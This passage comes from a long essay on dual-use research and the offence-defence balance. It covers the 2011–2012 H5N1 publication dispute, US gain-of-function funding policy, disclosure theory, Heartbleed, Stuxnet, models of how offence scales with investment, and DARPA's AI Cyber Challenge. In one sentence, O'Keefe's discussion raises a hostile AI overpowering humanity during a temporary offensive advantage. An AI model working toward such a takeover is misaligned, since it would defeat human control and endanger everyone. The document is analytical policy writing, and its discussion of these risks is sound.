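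He doubts that leaving dangerous material out of an AI model's training data will work for long. The Arc Institute, a research organisation, trained a model called Evo 2 on genetic data but excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms, so the model performs very poorly on them. But companies developing gene therapies need knowledge of these viruses, which gives them a strong commercial reason to add the data back.

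The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen (2024) quotes him in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* and gives quantum mechanics as his own favourite example. Quantum mechanics helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, and also to nuclear weapons. Nielsen believes nobody could have had those benefits without the weapons.

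In a footnote, however, Nielsen concedes that his argument about control is only a heuristic and does not directly apply to nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion requires crossing a threshold beyond which a chain reaction runs away, and nobody crosses it by reversing a beneficial adjustment. He therefore makes a weaker claim, that deeper understanding gives people more control over matter and that nothing guarantees this control will serve good ends more than bad ones. He thinks whether it does is an empirical question about our universe.

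The weaker claim is hard to deny, but it leaves out what each use requires. Any physics library has books on quantum mechanics, and a small company can use the theory to design a laser, but a nuclear bomb also takes fissile material. The harmful use needs far more than the beneficial one, and no private person or group has acquired a nuclear bomb in a century of open teaching. Some useful discoveries can hardly be used for harm. Doctors learned in the nineteenth century that washing their hands saved patients' lives, and a malicious person can do little with that knowledge.

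In other cases the harmful use needs far less knowledge. An anaesthetist trains for years to keep patients both unconscious and alive, and killing them would take much less training. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 had to steer airliners but not land them. In both examples only a narrow range of actions is beneficial, and most actions outside that range do harm.

Viruses are a mixed case. A treatment that uses them has to be safe for nearly every patient, which an attacker need not worry about. But an attacker who wanted to cause an epidemic would need a virus that spreads from person to person, which gene therapy does not require, so mastering gene therapy would not be enough. Research into what makes a virus spread, including work that two teams completed in 2011, bears directly on that problem.

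### The dispute over bird flu

H5N1 is a type of influenza that mainly infects birds. Between 2003 and early 2012 health authorities confirmed about 600 human cases, more than half of them fatal, but the virus rarely passed between people. Some virologists thought it never would. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a version that could spread through the air between mammals in the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

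The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a recommendation before and could not enforce it. Both journals agreed to wait while governments looked for a way to share the details with people who had a good reason to see them.

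Supporters of full publication argued that it would help people monitoring bird flu watch for the dangerous changes in wild viruses and help vaccine makers prepare. Peter Palese, who had helped to reconstruct the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, pointed out that publishing that work had let other scientists discover that existing vaccines and drugs offered protection. Others thought secrecy was futile because Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

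Opponents replied that few of the countries with infected poultry could analyse samples quickly enough to act on a warning. They did not think such an uncertain benefit could justify risking millions of lives. Some feared an accident more than an attack. They thought nobody should have done the experiments and that the debate about publication had come too late.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, dominated by influenza specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Participants could not find a practical way to share the details selectively.

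On 30 March, after reading revised versions of the papers, the board reversed its advice, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then it was clear that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to the animals than early accounts had suggested. The majority judged that the details would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research and might improve surveillance. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

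The Dutch government then applied export law, in which "dual use" concerns weapons and foreign armies, and required Fouchier to get a licence before sending his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

No one is known to have misused either paper. This is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because few people have had the skill to misuse them.

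### From reviewing research to refusing to fund it

A 2004 report by a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink led to the creation of the advisory board. The Fink report listed seven kinds of experiment, such as making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recommended that scientists discuss them with reviewers before starting the work or publishing it. It relied largely on scientists to regulate themselves.

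The bird flu dispute exposed a weakness in this approach. The government had paid for the experiments, yet the board saw the results only when they were ready to print. On 29 March 2012, the day before the board's reversal, the government issued a policy requiring its agencies to review research on 15 germs and toxins much earlier. In 2014 it gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty. That October, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review of proposals that might create more dangerous pandemic germs. A 2024 policy combined these rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

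President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the 2024 policy took effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026 bars agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, making it more transmissible and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds mirror organisms. If research merely could lead to one of these outcomes, an independent body has to review it before an agency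 funds it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the ban, which he says covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He notes that most of its seven categories appeared in the Fink report. Fink's committee wanted its list to start a discussion about risky experiments, but the government now uses a similar list to deny them funding.

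The policy lists information hazards among the possible negative consequences. A project could therefore be too dangerous to fund because of what readers might learn from it, even if the germ would never leave the laboratory. Yet another clause exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation "of concern". A design could also give readers dangerous information, but the policy's main restrictions apply only once someone proposes to make the agent.

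Privately funded research mostly escapes the policy's restrictions. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report any privately funded work that falls into the dangerous categories. But according to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the policy acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would take a new law. A company with no federal funding can continue the work, though this may hurt its chances of getting federal funding later.

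Even some scientists who want stricter oversight dislike the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thinks the rules could prove too lax or too strict. Both readings are possible because the text prohibits research outright, but a footnote contains an instruction to weigh the possible benefits for medicines and vaccines against the harms. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees the rules as an attempt to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

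The new gain-of-function policy takes effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). How strict it will be depends on guidance that each agency has to write, and the policy gives the deadline for that guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects will stay suspended until the guidance and the review body exist.

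The policy also restricts what scientists may make public, though less firmly than it restricts their research. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The safety plan for a reviewed project can limit what its scientists share, or require them to alert a journal before they submit a paper. But the policy does not ban the publication of risky results outright, and it only suggests that journals consider reviewing such manuscripts more strictly. If a funded project or a private laboratory produces an unexpected and dangerous result, authors and editors may still face much the same decision as in 2012.

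### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose assessing a publication by comparing how much it would help people who want to do harm with how much it would help people trying to prevent it. They set aside the other benefits of openness, such as faster medical progress, so a paper that fails their test might still be worth publishing.

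Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have acquired the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from one another, or to those who could not understand or apply it. It makes more difference to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". For a laboratory technique, this group would include many scientists in neighbouring fields.

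Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this justification. They want each researcher to ask what the whole field should do, because nobody would hold back if everyone used this argument. Their approach makes sense for a field that can agree on rules and enforce them. But if rivals will publish regardless, a scientist who holds back gives up the credit and protects people only briefly.

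Defenders may also know about a danger already, in which case a warning adds nothing. If they do not, the warning's value depends on whether anyone can devise a fix and how easily the fix can spread. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the code once. But when a researcher revealed a weakness in master-key systems in 2003, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, where a design for enriching uranium would help a country build a bomb but not protect its people from one.

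How widely a fix is installed can matter as much as whether one exists. Suppose, to take an invented example, that ten attackers know of a software flaw that would stay open for 100 weeks without a fix. Each affected computer then faces 10 × 100, or 1,000, attacker-weeks of exposure. Publication raises the number of attackers who know of the flaw to 1,000, but it also brings a fix. Owners who install the fix within half a week cut their exposure to 500 attacker-weeks, while those who never install it face 100,000. If 5 per cent of owners never install it, average exposure rises to about 5,500, more than five times what it would have been without publication. If publication brought no fix, every computer would face 100,000.

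Software researchers usually favour disclosure, and their habits have influenced other fields. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse. Critics responded with arguments from computer security, such as the argument that defenders need access to a threat to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider the analogy with computer security weak. When criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

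The habit makes more sense for a flaw like Heartbleed, which affected software that hundreds of thousands of websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had gone unnoticed for two years, but in the spring of 2014 engineers at Google and at a Finnish security company found it independently within weeks of each other. Attackers might soon have found it too, if they had not already. The software's developers released a small fix on 7 April, the day they announced the flaw.

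Heartbleed was also easy to exploit, and within days someone had used it to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency. Each server's owner had to install the fix, and many did not. The security researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet soon after the announcement and found about 600,000 vulnerable servers. Two months later he found about 300,000. Disclosure was probably still right, because nobody could have delivered a fix to so many strangers in secret, and a flaw that two teams had just found was unlikely to stay hidden.

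The bird flu studies differ on nearly every point. Few laboratories could have produced the findings independently, and none was known to belong to anyone who wanted an epidemic. Publication therefore gave potential attackers information they would probably not otherwise have had, although few would have had the skill to use it. Defenders gained a better idea of what to look for in wild viruses, but detecting a dangerous virus does not stop it, and a new influenza vaccine takes months to produce and then has to reach billions of people. The general warning that H5N1 might become able to spread between people was public by the end of 2011 and did not depend on the details of the studies.

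By this reasoning, the board's original advice, to publish the warning and give the details only to people who could use them for defence, was better than full publication. It failed because nobody had a system for deciding who should receive the details. The case for restricting them is far from certain, since they offered only modest help to either side and Shevlane and Dafoe provide no way to measure it. They point out that the greater the potential harm, the more a decision to publish matters, whichever side it favours. With a virus that might kill millions, even a small error in judging who gains more could do great harm.

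## What the offence-defence balance is and how it changes

Shevlane and Dafoe judge a publication by whether it helps attackers or defenders more. The argument's fifth premise is a similar but much broader claim, that defences will not stop a catastrophic attack in time. If this is false, civilisation could avoid serious harm even if cheap weapons existed and some people were eager to use them. Scholars developed the idea of an offence-defence balance to explain wars between states, and applying it to one person requires several changes.

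### Measuring the balance by cost

The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over offence, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If a fort costs much less than the army needed to capture it, two nervous neighbours can both build forts and both be safer. If conquest is cheaper than defence, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants a war.

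Dual-use research makes it hard to tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A laboratory that studies a virus to stop it can look much like one that intends to spread it.

Jervis described the relative ease of attack both by how much each side achieves for what it invests and by how much a side gains from moving first. According to *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which examines what happens when both sides invest more, most later scholars have kept only the comparison of investments. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined that comparison precisely, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. A high ratio favours defence, and a falling ratio means that attack is getting easier.

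Sean Lynn-Jones had proposed a similar measure in 1995. In his example, a state must spend $3m to successfully attack a neighbour that spends $1m on defence, so the balance is 3 to 1. This definition implies that an attacker would need $6m to overcome $2m of defence. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio instead depends on what the defender has deployed, so it can differ between a lightly defended border and a heavily defended one, even if both sides use the same weapons.

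### Why there is no single balance

People often say that cyberspace favours attackers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean the same way but have reached no consensus. Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argues that such sweeping claims are misguided because nobody can assess the balance without specifying the technologies involved and the skills of the organisations using them.

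Slayton's measure takes what an operation is worth to each side and subtracts what it costs. If an attack costs $1,000 and preventing it costs $10,000, the attacker has a tenfold advantage by cost alone. But if prevention saves the defender $1m and the attack would earn the attacker only $500, the defender comes out $990,000 ahead by preventing it, while the attacker would lose $500 by attacking. The calculation changes for somebody who wants to cause harm for its own sake, because the value of the attack to them is then the damage it does.

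Skill affects the costs on both sides. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Slayton's paper attributes the apparent advantage of cyber attackers mainly to poor management by defenders and to the attackers' relatively simple goals, such as stealing a list of passwords. Wrecking machinery through a computer network is far more complex, and the brief concludes that it often costs more to achieve than to prevent.

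Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attackers used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. Slayton estimates that the operation was relatively ineffective and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. This conclusion rests on one operation about which governments have disclosed little, but it shows that counting break-ins can be a misleading way to judge the balance.

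Skill also affects the offence-defence balance outside computing. Aum Shinrikyo failed with germs and succeeded with nerve gas, but a group with a trained bacteriologist might have had the opposite results.

Each attack has its own offence-defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that there is no single balance but keep the concept, defining it relative to a form of conflict, an objective and a set of actors. Historians who describe how the balance has shifted over the centuries usually mean the balance for European states trying to capture territory. For the fifth premise, the attacker is one person or a small group, the target is the population of a large city or more, and the goal is to kill on a catastrophic scale. A defence that reduced the deaths from a million to ten thousand would count as a success by that standard, although ten thousand deaths would be a terrible failure in ordinary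 policing.

### When the attacker is one person

Even among states, an offensive advantage may not always lead to war. In a 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon suggested that such an advantage could make wars less predictable and so discourage cautious leaders from starting them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. As the advantage shifts towards offence, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

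These arguments depend on leaders having a country to lose. A government considering a nuclear attack must expect retaliation against its cities, whereas a person who intends to die in his attack has no cities to protect and does not fear prison. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is by definition the people no such threat would stop. Punishment also requires identifying the attacker, and American authorities took almost seven years to name the man they believed sent the anthrax letters. Deterrence may still work on the suppliers, colleagues and friends whose help an attacker needs, since most of them want to keep living normal lives.

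If deterrence fails, defenders have to stop the attempts themselves. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts would nearly solve a problem like smuggling, but it may not be enough against weapons that could each devastate civilisation, because the defence fails if a single attack succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, defenders would have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts.

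The attacker has a similar difficulty within each attempt, because he must get every step right. If a plot has ten steps, and each carries a 20 per cent chance that someone will notice it, about 89 per cent of such plots will fail. Defenders therefore have a large advantage against any one plotter, but would almost certainly miss at least one of a hundred. To judge the fifth premise, we need to know the number of attempts as well as the balance between one attacker and one defender.

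A rich defender can afford to spend far more than an attacker. If an attack costs $100,000 and preventing it costs a thousand times as much, the defence costs $100m, which a rich government can easily pay. The total cost depends heavily on whether one defence works against many attackers. A $100m programme that stops everyone who might try the same attack costs no more if there are a thousand more attackers. But if each attacker can choose a different weapon, and each weapon needs its own $100m defence, a thousand attackers could require $100bn. Sotos's pessimism about how long civilisations last depends on something like the second case, in which new attacks keep appearing for a very long time.

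### Whether harm is easier than help

Some philosophers believe destruction has an advantage almost everywhere. In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue that it is practically easier to harm people than to benefit them. They are responding to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is optimistic that people can improve the very long-term future, partly because people sometimes help others purely for the others' sake but rarely harm others purely for the sake of harming them. Persson and Savulescu agree about these motives, but reply that much of what people do to one another is accidental, or a side effect of looking after themselves and their families. If harm is easier than help, more of these unintended effects will be bad than good.

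In an earlier reply to objections from the philosopher John Harris, Persson and Savulescu argued that scientists should look for biological ways to make people more moral, because people already have the means to wipe out life on Earth and traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent it. They considered cognitive enhancement and technological progress especially troubling while it remains easier to harm than to benefit.

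The claim is plausible for a single act. Anybody with a match can burn down a house that took months to build. It is less convincing for the total effect of what people do, because benefits can accumulate. Smallpox vaccination has saved far more people than any murderer has killed, and everyone born since the disease disappeared benefits without having to do anything. But eradication took decades of cooperation among many countries, which supports Persson and Savulescu's view that doing good takes a lot of work. Even if they are right that science increases the power to harm more than the power to help, its benefits could still make it worth having.

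Persson and Savulescu's comparison also differs from the offence-defence balance because they compare harming people with benefiting them, whereas a defender only has to prevent the harm. Rebuilding a burnt house costs far more than burning it, but a fireproof door costs less than rebuilding. Defence can therefore have the advantage even when destroying is easier than creating. The difference between creating and destroying matters most when people can't prevent the damage and can only repair it.

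### How more effort on both sides can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the offence-defence balance can shift even when attackers and defenders both double their efforts. Whether it shifts towards attackers or defenders depends on how much effort both sides were making to begin with.

A contest success function, F(A, D), describes a conflict by giving the success that an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Investments can be sums of money or amounts of military capability, such as divisions of tanks. Success can be all or nothing, such as winning or losing a war, or a matter of degree, such as the area of land captured.

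The function yields two measures of the balance. The *ratio-for-success* is D divided by the smallest attacking investment that would achieve a chosen level of success. The *success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does at a fixed ratio between the investments. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the traditional ratio, dividing defence by attack, so Lynn-Jones's 3 to 1 becomes one-third and a larger number means an easier attack.

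The balance scales offensively if these measures rise as both sides invest more, and defensively if they fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in two very different kinds of conflict the measures first rise and then fall as investment grows, a pattern they call OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive".

The first is a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so he spreads his soldiers evenly along the border, while the attacker concentrates his at a few points. Only a limited number of soldiers can usefully fight in one place, and attacking is harder than holding a position. In the version that Garfinkel and Dafoe graph, the border has ten possible points of attack, and to break through at any of them the attackers need to outnumber the defenders there by more than two to one.

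Suppose that at most 10,000 soldiers from each army can fight at each point, and that both armies are always the same size. With 10,000 soldiers each, the attacker sends everyone to one point, where he meets only 1,000 defenders. He loses 2,000 men and gets 8,000 through. With 20,000 each, he attacks two points, meets 2,000 defenders and loses 4,000 men at each, and gets 12,000 through. With 40,000 each, he attacks four points, but each now has 4,000 defenders, and only 8,000 of his men get through. With 50,000 each, none get through. The attack eventually fails because larger armies put more defenders at every point, while the attacker can still send only 10,000 men to each.

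Two campaigns of the Second World War resemble the model. In 1940 Germany went around the Maginot Line, the fortifications along part of France's eastern border. France had not extended them to the north, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap. In 1944 the Allies spread false information about where they would land, so that Germany had to guard many beaches besides those in Normandy. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that much larger forces on both sides could have let Germany defend every plausible landing site. With much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything. Nobody can test these claims, but they fit what the commanders were trying to do.

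The second conflict is the search for flaws in software. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers have found but its maintainers and users have not. In the model, each side finds flaws at random, in proportion to its effort, and the attacker can exploit only those that the defender missed. The expected number of zero-days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share that the defender misses.

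If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect about 9 zero-days, because the two searches will hardly overlap. He can expect 25 if each side finds 50, 9 if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

The early part of this pattern agrees with a pessimistic argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla. He argued that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one, so fixing it does little to reduce the attacker's supply of flaws. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated analysis of the question supports his claim but doesn't settle it. In their model, his claim holds when both sides find only a small share of the flaws, but no longer holds once they find nearly all of them.

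### A simplified illustration with one hundred flaws

The expected number of zero-days matters to a spy agency that wants a stockpile, but a lone attacker may need only one. A simplified calculation, which differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, shows how much needing only one changes the result.

Suppose again that a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability q, independently of each other and of the other flaws. An attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. For any given flaw, the probability of this is q(1 − q), because the attacker must find it and the defender must miss it. The probability that the attack succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^100.

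| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When q rises from 0.001 to 0.01, both sides become ten times better at finding flaws, but the defender ends up much worse off. As q rises further, an attack becomes practically certain to succeed, and remains so until both sides find almost every flaw. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.95, the attacker loses four-fifths of the flaws that only he knew about, but his chance of success hardly changes. Even when each side finds 99 per cent of the flaws, he is more likely than not to succeed. OD-scaling is therefore much less reassuring when attackers need a single opening than when they need many.

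Additional attackers matter a great deal early on, when q is low, and very little later, when it is high. With ten independent attackers instead of one, the chance that at least one succeeds at q = 0.01 rises from 63 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent. At q = 0.99 it stays at about 63 per cent, because the defender leaves only about one flaw open and a single attacker would almost certainly find it. So if the danger comes from a large number of hostile people, a defence that covers nearly every weakness protects far better than one that covers most weaknesses.

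### What defence needs in order to win

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling. First, a defender who fully covers a point is nearly sure to hold it. Second, with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Third, at lower levels of investment, the attacker is likely to outmatch the defender somewhere. Fourth, the attack fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something significant if it succeeds at any one.

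The defence eventually wins in the illustration because three assumptions let it close every flaw. First, the number of flaws is fixed at 100. If programmers keep adding new ones, defenders have to find them faster than they appear. Second, a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, about half of the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed were still vulnerable two months after a fix existed. Third, the two sides improve together. If attackers found 99 per cent of the flaws while defenders stayed at 90 per cent, about ten would remain open and an attack would be practically certain.

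The assumption that the two sides search independently favours the attacker. If both used the same automated tool, they would tend to find the same flaws, and the defender would fix many of the ones the attacker was counting on. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think that automation might help defenders even before they can find most of the flaws, though they consider its short-term effect ambiguous.

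Missile defence probably doesn't meet the conditions. Suppose that each missile fired to protect a ship has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the incoming missile it is aimed at, and that half of the missiles that get past would hit the ship. If each side fires 10 missiles, on average two get past and one hits. If each side fires 100, on average ten hit. The defenders would need a wall of missiles with no gaps, but missiles packed that closely would interfere with one another, so increases on both sides keep helping the attacker, however many missiles they fire. Small drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that large enough swarms could eventually protect a target.

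They list attacks with pathogens and various forms of terrorism as subjects for later work, so their results are not evidence that defence will eventually win against engineered disease. Defence would win only if there were something like a fixed number of ways for an infection to spread and defenders could close each one for everybody.

Technology can also change the balance by creating a new form of conflict, as the spread of computers did, or by changing an old one, as the machine gun did. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), an article for the military affairs website War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that such changes are especially hard to predict because people discover the best tactics only by fighting. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had given defence a large advantage.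 Changes in quantity, such as the number of soldiers or of software flaws found, may follow more regular patterns.

Artificial intelligence is likely to bring both kinds of change, which is one reason people disagree about its effects. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that automation will help cyber defenders more than attackers, because attackers depend on creative deception. But if AI mainly multiplies the number of flaws each side can find, OD-scaling suggests that attackers could benefit first.

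### Whether the balance has changed in the past

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that the balance hardly ever moves, which would make the reasoning above less important. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies greatly from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok asks why it was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and air strikes.

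Tabarrok finds the same stability in computing and genome sequencing. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and anyone can now carry more computing power in their pocket than IBM had produced by then. In his view, computer crime has become a nuisance but has not endangered a large share of the internet's economic value. Genome sequencing has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on the number or severity of biological attacks. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why it would differ from every earlier technology.

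His evidence from biology is weak, because cheap sequencing does not give people laboratory skills, and few people have been capable of such attacks. On computing, one reader pointed out that outsiders can hardly judge the balance because so little is public about governments' cyber operations.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that the graph of war deaths does not measure the balance. The balance is usually defined for two states and the territory they might fight over, whereas the death rate covers the whole world. According to the theory, an advantage for offence should lead to more wars, but an advantage for defence should make wars longer, as in the trenches of the First World War. Either can kill a great many people, so the death rate could stay steady even if the balance changed a lot.

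O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, since some scholars expect the number of states to fall when offence has the advantage. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land. He is almost certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 per cent. Territory is an imperfect measure too, because states also grow through migration, purchase and better administration, and a large country may be easy to govern even though it was hard to conquer.

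There is also direct evidence that technology has shifted the balance in particular kinds of fighting. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, Ben Stewart pointed to castles, which favoured defenders until cannon could knock them down, and to the machine guns and tanks of the First World War. According to a 2021 article from the US National Defense University Press, social, economic and political pressures constantly shift the balance, and technology alone does not explain the shifts. Tabarrok could reply that these swings cancelled out over the centuries, which would explain why his graph is so flat.

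O'Keefe argues that even a temporary swing towards offence can be enough to destroy a society. Many societies no longer exist because another state conquered or exterminated them while it had the advantage, and it did not help them that the conqueror later had to defend itself. He is mainly concerned with a hostile AI that might overpower humanity during such a period. The same reasoning applies to OD-scaling. If one successful attack could devastate civilisation, a defensive advantage that arrived ten years later would be too late to prevent it.

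O'Keefe also points to the peaks in the graph rather than the average. No war before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several in each later century did. This could mean that weapons have become more destructive even after accounting for defences, which O'Keefe distinguishes from an advantage for offence. One of his readers suggested instead that wars may have become larger and more synchronised without becoming deadlier for the countries that fight them. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the world's death rate, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. It is not possible to tell from the graph which explanation is right.

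The record also can't include weapons that nobody built. The pseudonymous writer gwern noted, in another comment on Tabarrok's post, that governments could have made nuclear weapons far more destructive than the ones they built. They held back because such weapons have no practical use for anyone who wants to keep living on Earth. Fewer than ten governments have ever had that choice, which is a very small sample for predicting what a much larger number of individuals would do.

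Tabarrok's explanation for the stability, which he calls underdeveloped, is that every attacker is also a defender. A country that invades another must hold what it has taken, and a hacker has to protect his own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore helps and hurts the same people, and their relative power may not change much. Attackers also have an incentive to develop defences against the weapons they invent, because their rivals will soon copy the weapons.

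The explanation is reasonable for states, but it does not apply to the attackers in the fifth premise. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied to Tabarrok that a person who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not trying to defend anything. In the same discussion, David Manheim argued that if the balance has stayed stable because attackers need to protect themselves, people should worry more about biological weapons than the historical record would suggest, because attackers who have no such need could acquire them.

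## Attack and defence in software and in disease

An attacker with nothing to protect can ignore the risks that restrain states, so his success depends on how good the defences are against the attack he chooses. Most discussion of what one person could do concerns attacks on software and attacks using disease. Both can reach millions of people with little effort, because malicious programs and germs can be copied by the computers and bodies they infect. They differ in how fast defenders can respond and how much of the damage is permanent.

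| | Software | Contagious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying an attack | Almost nothing | High for whoever makes the agent, nothing once people infect one another |
| Spread without further effort | Some malicious programs spread by themselves, but most break-ins do not | Yes, through each infected person |
| Time to make a fix | Minutes to weeks | Six months to a year for recent pandemic vaccines |
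| Who must adopt the fix | The owner of each affected machine, or a single company if it runs the service for everybody | A large share of the population, often billions of people |
| Whether people can undo the damage | Usually, if they have backups, but not if secrets leak or machinery breaks | Economies recover, but the dead do not |

### Finding and fixing flaws automatically

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well machines can defend software. Seven teams reached the final with systems that search code for flaws and write patches without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), which drew on the organisers' database, each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems searched 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted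 63 flaws.

Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and fixed 43, or 68 per cent, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early news reports, such as one by Axios, gave 77 and 61 per cent because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and only later corrected the total. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 per cent and fixed 25 per cent. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

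These rates combine the work of seven teams, so a defender with only one of the systems might do worse. The simple model of OD-scaling assumes that defenders close every flaw they find, but the systems found 11 that they could not fix. An attacker with the same tools would also know about those 11 and might need only one. None of the teams found the other nine. Some of these flaws might be of little use to an attacker, since some programming mistakes do no serious harm.

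The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11. The software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18. This small overlap is consistent with Rescorla's claim that separate searches rarely find the same flaw, although the maintainers were probably not searching nearly as hard as the systems.

### Automated attacks

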